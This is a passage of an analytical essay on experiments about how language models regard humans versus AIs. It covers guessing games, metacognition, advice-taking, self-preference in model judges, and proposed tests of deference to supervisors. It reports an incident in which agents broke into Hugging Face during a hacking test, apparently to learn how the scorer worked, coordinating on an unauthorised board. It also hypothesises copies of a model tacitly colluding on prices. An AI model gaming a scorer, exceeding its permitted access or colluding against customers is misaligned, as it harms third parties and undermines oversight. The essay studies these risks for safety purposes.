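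If we assume a correlation of 0.5 between models from the same company, the t value for the AI-attribution gap across all 28 models falls from 8.3 to about 3.5, which is still significant with so few independent cases. The t value for the self-label gap in means falls from 2.9 to 1.2, which is not significant. Even a correlation of 0.2 would lower it to 1.7. The gap between humans and AIs also appears in models from all three companies, which is better evidence than the number of models.

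### Stated reasons and actual causes

A model's explanation doesn't settle why it changed its guess. Kim asked for the reasoning before the number so that models would think first instead of justifying a number they had already given. This order lets the written reasoning affect the guess but doesn't guarantee that it does. Zhang and Sarkar review research that found models often act on features of a prompt that their explanations never mention.

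Gao and colleagues found that some of the models' explanations don't fit their choices. GPT-4 attributed its choice of 19 in the 11–20 game to loss aversion. But it chose the same way in another version of the game, where every request below 20 costs the player the same amount, so a loss-averse player has no reason to prefer 19 to 17. GPT-3.5 often picked 12, 15 or 16 and claimed that its pick was the highest request that guaranteed a profit, but the highest such request is 20.

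Zhang and Sarkar have the best evidence that a player's written reasoning produces its number. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each player's reasoning without seeing the submitted number and extracted what the player expected its opponent to do. When the prompt described the opponent's depth of reasoning, the stated expectations and the submitted numbers agreed closely at every level. We would expect this if the reasoning produced the number, but a model could also reach the number another way and then write reasoning that fits it.

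Editing the model's reasoning would be a stricter test. A researcher could stop a model after it writes that people's guesses will average 30, change the 30 to 12, and let it continue. If the final guess falls from 20 to 8, the written expectation affects the choice, but if it stays at 20, something else produced the number.

### Why responding to "like you" isn't self-knowledge

In Kim's test, a changed guess against AIs "like you" counts as a sign that a model represents its own way of making decisions. A few lines of code with no such representation could pass by returning 20 when the prompt contains "humans", 5 for "other AI models" and 3 for "like you". A system that represented its decision-making perfectly could still fail if it guessed 0 against every opponent.

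The prompts supply some of the model's apparent self-knowledge, because the phrase "other AI models" implies that the recipient is an AI model too. The model then needs only a belief about how AI systems play to lower its guess, and a person pretending to be a chatbot could do the same.

As a defender of Kim could argue, "like you" has to refer to something, and in some cases a model may well use what it knows about its own abilities to work out what to expect. This wouldn't show that the model has special access to itself, because it could have learned from its training text that GPT-5 is good at mathematics, which anybody could know from a press release. A convincing test needs to look for something the model knows about itself that an outsider doesn't.

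*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) adapts methods from research on animals, which can't report what they know. In the Delegate Game, a model works with an imaginary teammate to get as many questions right as possible. It first sees how well the teammate did on earlier questions, then decides whether to answer each new question or leave it to the teammate. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it would get wrong, which Ackerman identifies by having the model take the whole test separately beforehand.

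A model could also delegate questions that would look difficult to anyone, without using any internal signal of its own confidence. Ackerman therefore controls for a question's topic, length and other visible signs of difficulty, and measures how well the model's earlier correctness predicts its decision to answer. The highest value for any model and question set was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect.

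For models that reveal the probabilities behind their answers, Ackerman could compare their decisions with their uncertainty in the earlier test. The best of these models reached nearly 0.5 on this comparison. Newer models generally did better than older ones, but how hard a question looked often predicted their decisions at least as well as their own uncertainty did. The results also varied by type of question. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same game, eight of 11 models improved their accuracy on multiple-choice science questions by delegating, but only two did so on short factual questions.

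In the other test, the Second Chance Game, Ackerman tells the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and asks for a different one, without showing the earlier answer. To succeed, the model has to predict what it would have said and avoid it. In the control version, Ackerman says the answer was lost, to measure how often answers change anyway. Many models changed their answers more often than in the control, but at best about half as often as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed an increase on both sets of questions that guessing, picking implausible answers or adding noise couldn't explain.

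These results don't match Kim's classification. He counts Claude 3.5 Sonnet as lacking self-awareness, but it is the only model in Ackerman's study whose team outscored its better member. The margins were 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 pass Kim's test but did poorly in the Delegate Game relative to their general ability. The comparison is imperfect because Ackerman ran GPT-5 without extended reasoning and it very rarely delegated, but the mismatch still suggests that the two tests measure different things.

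Ackerman's evidence has gaps as well. A company could have trained its model to know which subjects it is bad at, and no list of controls covers every visible sign of difficulty. But a model can't do well in these games just by holding an opinion about AI systems in general.

### A better experiment

A researcher could deal with most of these problems at once, starting by changing the game. Suppose eight warehouse managers each order between 0 and 100 crates, and the one whose order is closest to two thirds of the average plus 30 wins a bonus. The equilibrium is then 90, because two thirds of 90 is 60 and adding 30 gives 90. Starting from 50, successive steps of reasoning lead to about 63, 72 and 78. The target can't fall below 30, so the familiar answers of 0 and 22 are too low. Models can also miss the equilibrium in either direction, whereas the twelve that answered 0 in Kim's experiment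 could not have gone any lower.

The opponents should be real, so the researcher would first record two rounds played by three kinds of group: eight students, eight different models, and eight copies of the model to be tested. Everyone would get the same neutral instructions. The tested model would then take one player's place, and the researcher would describe the others in its prompt as "people", "game theorists", "AI models", "AI models like you" or just "players". The researcher would pair each label with each kind of group, so some labels would be false. To avoid the role-play problem in Alekseenko and colleagues' prompts, the researcher would leave any description of the tested model's abilities out of the prompt.

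In the first round, the label is the only information the model has about its opponents. It then sees the group's average and guesses again, which shows whether evidence overrides the label. In half of the runs, the model also predicts the average before each guess. Comparing the two halves shows whether asking for a prediction changes the guess. If a model expects people to average 60 and AIs to average 85, it should order about 71 crates against people and 87 against AIs.

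Five labels, three kinds of group and 20 wordings make 300 prompts. Running each prompt ten times gives 3,000 runs per model, 20 times as many as Kim ran, and most of the increase comes from using more varied prompts. The analysis should treat wordings and model families, rather than runs, as the independent cases.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The gap between "people" and "AI models" disappears in the new game | The old gap came largely from recall of the familiar game |
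| "Game theorists" moves the guess as far as "AI models" does | The model responds to expected skill, and AI is nothing special |
| The label changes the prediction, and the guess fits the prediction | The model expects the groups to play differently |
| The label changes the guess but not the prediction | The words affect the guess in some other way, such as by suggesting what the experimenter wants |
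| The label still matters after the model has seen the group's average | A stereotype is outweighing evidence |
| "AI models like you" changes neither the guess nor the prediction, compared with "AI models" | The self-label gap was specific to Kim's game or wording |

None of these results would show self-knowledge. To test for it, a researcher could ask two equally capable models to each predict the average order of a group of its own copies and a group of the other's copies, with the same information about both groups. If each model predicted its own copies better than the other model did, it would probably be using some knowledge of itself that the other lacked. If both predicted equally well, general knowledge about AI systems would be enough to explain their answers.

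## What self-rated rationality and self-preference imply for alignment and collaboration

Kim argues that a model with low expectations of people may work badly with them by discounting what they say, over-explaining its own reasoning or dominating decisions. He calls keeping such models deferential to human judgement a critical challenge. His experiment tested none of this, since the models received no advice from people and no instruction that conflicted with their own view. He leaves deference to later research.

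### From a guess to conduct at work

Kim's argument depends on four claims about a model that names 20 against people and 0 against AIs: it really expects people to reason less far, it expects the same outside the game, it then gives people's opinions less weight than they deserve, and it acts against their decisions. The experiment gives some support to the first claim, subject to the doubts about recall and wording, but doesn't test the other three.

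The argument runs together three things that can easily come apart:

- *Expecting people to reason fewer steps* is a prediction about what they will do. The guessing game can measure it.
- *Valuing their judgement less* means giving less weight to what they say about a question. How much weight they deserve depends largely on what they know. A sales manager who would name 33 in the guessing game may still know that a certain customer hates phone calls, which the model has no way of working out.
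- *Refusing their authority* means acting against a decision that is theirs to make. An accountant may think a client is hopeless with money and still not move any of it without permission.

A model is a better partner when it accurately predicts how people will act. Suppose a model plans an office evacuation. If it assumes that everyone will work out the quickest route and allow for queues, the plan will fail, because many people will head for the door they came in by. Training a model to guess 0 against people might remove the gap that worries Kim, but it would make the model worse at predicting people and no more respectful of them.

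A low opinion of people in one game also needn't extend to other tasks. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm at 27 tasks, from estimating air traffic to recommending music. In mid-2024 all eight models trusted the experts more, by between 5 and 31 points out of 100 on average. When the test was repeated in January 2026 with six newer models, the average gaps were close to zero, though the models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would explain and still tended to favour people at subjective tasks. Only GPT-5 had a statistically significant average gap in favour of algorithms, and only just (p = 0.04). GPT-5 guesses about 22 against humans and 0 against AIs, so a model can have a large gap in the guessing game and only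 a modest one in general trust.

Models can also overstep people's authority without rating people's reasoning poorly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and concluded that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to learn how the test's scorer worked. An agent that puts its task ahead of its limits could do this even if it rated people's reasoning very highly.

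### Whose advice models follow

If models discounted people in general, they should follow advice from people less than the same advice from AIs. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested this with Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model answered three kinds of yes-or-no question, 300 of each. The prompt then attributed an answer to experts, friends or other language models, in a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO". The advice was right half the time, whoever supposedly gave it.

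In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The researchers counted how often the tested model sided with the person when it changed its original answer.

| | Reading comprehension | Multi-step reasoning | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the wrong answer after nine experts did | 36.5% | 39.0% | 63.9% |
| Gave the wrong answer after nine language models did | 16.0% | 15.5% | 38.7% |
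| Sided with an expert against a model, when changing | 91.2% | 94.7% | 81.3% |
| Sided with a friend against a model, when changing | 39.8% | 37.9% | 27.9% |

Without advice, the models got 10 to 12 percent of the reading questions wrong. Wrong advice from nine language models raised that error rate by about five percentage points, and wrong advice from nine human experts raised it by about 25. The models look too deferential to human experts.

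Ordinary people had much less influence. Nine friends had about as much influence as nine language models, and a single friend usually had less than a single model. The asymmetry is clearest in Llama's answer probabilities. Compared with having no advice, Llama's odds of agreeing with a friend about a reading question typically fell by a factor of about 12 when the friend was right and a language model was wrong, but hardly changed when the friend was wrong and the model was right. This is fairly good evidence that at least one model discounts correct advice from people, though models changed their final answers in only 4 to 10 percent of the cases involving a friend.

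However, the experiment doesn't separate being human from being skilled, because it has human experts and human friends but no "expert AI". A friend's answer may deserve little weight if it comes without a reason, and a model that reads "domain expert" may be responding to the source being an expert rather than human.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) used participant labels that don't mention skill. They showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven other participants and counted how often each model switched from its own answer to that one. Some labels distinguished AI assistants from humans, some distinguished the model's own family from GPT models, and some only put participants in a blue or a green group.

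| Who made the mistake | How often the model adopted it |
|---|---|
| Participants with no label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Models of the same family | 16.4% |
| GPT models | 6.9% |
| The model's own colour group | 16.4% |
| The other colour group | 4.2% |

The models followed AIs significantly more than unlabelled participants. They followed humans slightly less than unlabelled participants, but that difference is not significant. So the models gave extra weight to AIs without clearly penalising people. They also resisted humans less than they resisted GPT models or a group of another colour. These results are hard to reconcile with a ranking that puts people last.

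When one participant from the other group gave the right answer, the models became more likely to follow their own group's mistake. Averaged across the three kinds of label, the rate rose from 16.7 to 21.4 percent. This should worry anyone who expects a person to correct a group of AIs, although the rise was smallest for the AI and human labels.

All these figures come from models that had to answer immediately. When Soffer and colleagues let them reason first, the models adopted the unlabelled group's mistake only 6.7 percent of the time, and the difference between AI and human labels was no longer significant. But the researchers point out that companies may use cheaper, non-reasoning models for routine work. The experiment also used only mistaken majorities, so it can't show whether models ignore people who are right.

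The stated source of an answer sometimes has little effect on whether a model adopts it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o mini received a mistaken draft answer to questions it could answer correctly alone. It switched to a wrong answer 26.6 percent of the time when the prompt attributed the draft to a teammate, 25.0 percent when the prompt attributed it to an unverified tool, and 28.1 percent when the prompt gave no source. None of the prompts described the source as a person, but the results suggest that a detailed argument can matter more than its author.

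### Labels and track records

In most jobs, a model can learn more about a colleague than their label. Bo and colleagues showed models ten predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm, and the actual outcomes. One predictor was right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The model then had to bet an imaginary $100 on one of them. The next table gives the chance of betting on the better predictor, calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

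| Models | Human expert was better | Algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, mid-2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, mid-2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller models, January 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger models, January 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The 2024 models said they trusted human experts more, yet the smaller ones usually bet against an expert who was clearly better. Asking a model whether it respects human judgement is therefore a poor test of whether it will use that judgement. By 2026 the preference for algorithms had shrunk and was no longer quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

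This is the best evidence against Kim's worry, because an opinion that changes after ten examples won't do much harm among colleagues who work together for months. But it covers only an easy case, in which the predictors differed enormously and the model saw every outcome. A manager's advice about strategy may take years to prove right or wrong, and until then the model can rely only on its general expectations.

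### Models that prefer their own writing

Kim's self-label gap is about one point on a 100-point scale. Studies of models judging text have reported much larger self-preference. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that language models could distinguish their own summaries from those by people and other models. According to Long and Teplica's account of this study, models that recognised their own text better after extra training also favoured it more, even when people might rate the summaries about equally.

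A model that favours its own text may be right that the text is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by comparing a model's score for its own answer with a separate estimate of the answer's quality. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found that a model that gets a question wrong is also likely to be bad at judging answers to it, so it may choose its own wrong answer by mistake rather than from self-preference.

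Roytburg and colleagues replace the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and repeat the comparison. If a judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one 35 percent of the time, and other models' wrong answers 30 percent of the time, only the five-point difference counts as self-preference. When they applied this correction to four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues, about half of the results lost their statistical significance.

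The paper reports the overall effect in two incompatible ways. The introduction attributes 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, but the abstract gives the same figure as the share covered by results that remain significant. The introduction is probably right, since the measured bias falls by an average of 87 percent in 11 of the comparisons the paper tabulates.

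What remains is not spread evenly. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, judging answers to open-ended requests:

| Parameters | Chose its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
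| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The small models were close to guessing. The larger ones made fewer mistakes, but a higher share of those mistakes favoured their own answers. That would be a bad sign if it held for today's much larger models. A more innocent explanation is that the judge could be noticing differences in quality that the correction misses. The correction only requires both answers to be worse than the alternative, however much worse. A large model's losing answer may be nearly as good as the winner, while a small model's may be terrible.

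*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds no significant self-preference among ten judges after controlling for quality. Kimi K2.6 seemed to favour its own work most, but nearly every other judge also ranked that work among the best. The paper does find that telling judges whose work they are scoring biases them.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's preference between model names depended heavily on which model it was told it was. The researchers asked models to match good and bad words with the names of AI models. On its public website, GPT-4o favoured "GPT" over "Gemini" 98 percent of the time. Through the programming interface, where no hidden instruction tells the model its name, the figure was 53 percent, close to chance. It rose to 94 percent when the researchers told GPT-4o it was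 ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2 percent when they told it it was Gemini.

The assigned name also affected more practical judgements. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated a GPT-powered medical chatbot 4.77 out of 7 for safety and a Gemini-powered one 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it rated the GPT-powered chatbot 4.57 and the Gemini-powered one 5.12. In 20 of 24 such comparisons across two models, ratings significantly favoured the option linked to the assigned name. Asking the models to be neutral barely reduced this bias.

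This is a preference for whatever the prompt calls "you", and it is much easier to remove than a preference for a particular system, because developers can hide the names. It also complicates Kim's result, because he used the programming interface too. GPT-4o may not have been able to identify which model it was, so "AI models like you" may have added little to "AI models".

None of these judging experiments sets a model's preference for itself against its regard for people. Laurito and colleagues come closer in a 2025 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which reports that language models favour offers and other messages written by language models. If this holds in practice and a model screens job applications, an applicant who writes her own cover letter could lose to one who has a chatbot write it. Such a preference could harm people even if the model does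 not judge them irrational. It may be a preference for a familiar style, and comparing the models' choices with those of human readers would help to tell whether the machine-written messages were simply better.

### When models expect others to think alike

A model that expects other AIs to reason as it does can coordinate with them without exchanging messages. Suppose two copies must each pick one of ten meeting times, and succeed only if they pick the same one. If they choose at random, they match 10 percent of the time. If both have the same favourite and pick it 70 percent of the time, they match about half the time. If each also predicts that the other shares its favourite, both can pick it every time and always match.

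Thinking alike is a handicap when copies of a model need to do different things. Two copies dividing up a report may both start on the first chapter. To choose different chapters, they need something that distinguishes them, such as a different number in each prompt.

The same reasoning could produce coordination that people don't want. Imagine two shops run by copies of one model. Each can sell an item that costs £4 for either £10 or £8, and 100 customers buy from whichever shop is cheaper, splitting evenly if the prices match. If both charge £10, each earns £300. If both charge £8, each earns £200. If only one charges £8, it earns £400 and the other earns nothing. A shop that treats the other's price as fixed should therefore charge £8. But a shop that thinks there is more than an 80 percent chance that the other will make the same choice can expect to earn more by charging £10. If both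 do so, each customer pays £2 more, though the shops have never communicated.

This example is conjecture. The closest evidence is a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Kundu and colleagues, in which most models cooperated when told in the prompt that the other player reasoned similarly. Cooperation weakened when a third player joined, and real shops would seldom know which model sets a rival's prices.

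In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the agents achieved unwanted coordination by communicating. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Soffer and colleagues note that the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective". Cutting off such a board would stop this kind of coordination but not the kind seen between the two shops.

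Copies can also fail people without coordinating. If a company has one copy check another's work, both may have the same blind spot, so the checker may approve the other's mistake. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews some studies in which judges favour models from their own family, or models that behave like them, even after an adjustment for quality.

Language models can also be inconsiderate toward each other. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs of language-model agents gave less weight to a partner's preferences than pairs of people did, and compromised more readily when doing so raised their own rewards. Both partners were AIs, so a low opinion of people can't be the cause. A model that ignores a person's wishes at work may treat all its partners that way, whether they are people or AIs.

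### The cost of expecting perfect rationality

Overestimating how rational others are can be as harmful as underestimating it. Suppose a model makes a single offer on how to split £100, and if the other side rejects it, nobody gets anything. A perfectly rational opponent who cares only about money would accept £1, but many people would reject it as an insult. If 5 percent of people accept £1 and 95 percent accept £40, the model earns an average of £4.95 by offering £1 and £57 by offering £40.

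A similar problem arises in markets, the case Keynes had in mind. If a model calculates that a share trading at £80 is worth £50, and assumes that other traders are rational, it will bet on an immediate fall. But the other traders may expect one another to keep buying, so that the price reaches £120 first. The model then has a paper loss of £40 a share and may have to close its bet before the price falls, even if it was right about the value.

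Both sets of numbers are invented, and a model that plays badly in a guessing game might negotiate well. But the examples show why thinking people are less rational is not in itself a fault in a model, since in both cases the model would do better if it rated the other side's rationality lower. A model could also overestimate the rationality of other AIs, as the twelve models that named 0 would have done against the full field of 28.

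### How much to worry

Some of the evidence does support Kim. Llama gave a friend's correct answer less weight than a model's wrong one. Models without time to reason followed AIs more readily than unlabelled participants, and in tests by Bo and colleagues, newer models rated algorithms above human experts more often than older ones did. A bias of a few points could matter when a model screens a million applications, especially if many employers use the same model and it puts the same people at a disadvantage each time. As models improve, they will also be right to overrule people on more questions, which would make it harder to notice when they shouldn't.

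However, the models in these experiments were at least as likely to trust people too much. They adopted mistakes from human experts far more often than the same mistakes from AIs, and a model that accepts an expert's wrong answer about a medicine is dangerous too. The preference for AI sources mostly shrank when models could reason or see a track record. Kim's gap is about as large as accurate play requires, so it isn't enough to show prejudice.

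The disagreement is largely about authority, and these experiments provide almost no evidence on that. If a model will stop when told to by someone it considers a poor reasoner, then its opinion of people mostly affects efficiency. If its obedience depends on that opinion, even an accurate opinion is dangerous, because a model that really reasons better than its supervisors would have grounds to ignore them. The second possibility seems more worrying than anything in the guessing game, and a developer could test for it directly.

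### What developers could measure

To test whether an agent respects authority, a developer could give it a harmless task in a simulated office and, halfway through, have a supervisor tell it to stop for a reason the agent has grounds to think is mistaken. The supervisor would have the same right to stop the work in every run, but the prompt would describe the supervisor as brilliant, ordinary or bad at reasoning. The agent may object, but it should stop equally often in all three cases. If it stopped less often for the supervisor described as bad at reasoning, that would show that a low opinion of someone weakens their authority with the agent.

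A test of advice should separately vary whether the adviser is a person or an AI, whether the prompt calls them an expert, and whether they are right. The score for each source should be how much more often the model accepts correct advice than mistaken advice. A model that accepts all advice from people, or none of it, would score badly. Some runs should include the advisers' track records, with a smaller gap than the 90 versus 50 percent that Bo and colleagues used.

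Running both tests on the models Kim tested that are still available would check his claim. If models whose play differs more between "humans" and "AI models" also reject more correct human advice, the game is a useful warning sign. If the two are unrelated, developers can ignore the game and measure advice-taking directly.

When models judge text, developers can hide the authors' names and apply the correction that Roytburg and colleagues propose. For groups of agents, Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting each model's answer before it sees the others', and weighing evidence instead of claimed credentials. Del Giudice and colleagues cite a study in which debating agents judged their own and others' answers more evenly once the researchers removed the labels showing who wrote each one.

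Hiding names won't remove similarities in how copies reason, so developers should also compare groups of copies with mixed groups. They could plant errors in a model's work, then compare how many a copy of that model misses with how many an equally capable model from another company misses. For markets, they could run the two shops with and without a line telling each model that its rival is a copy. If prices are higher with that line, customers are paying more because each model expects its rival to reason as it does.
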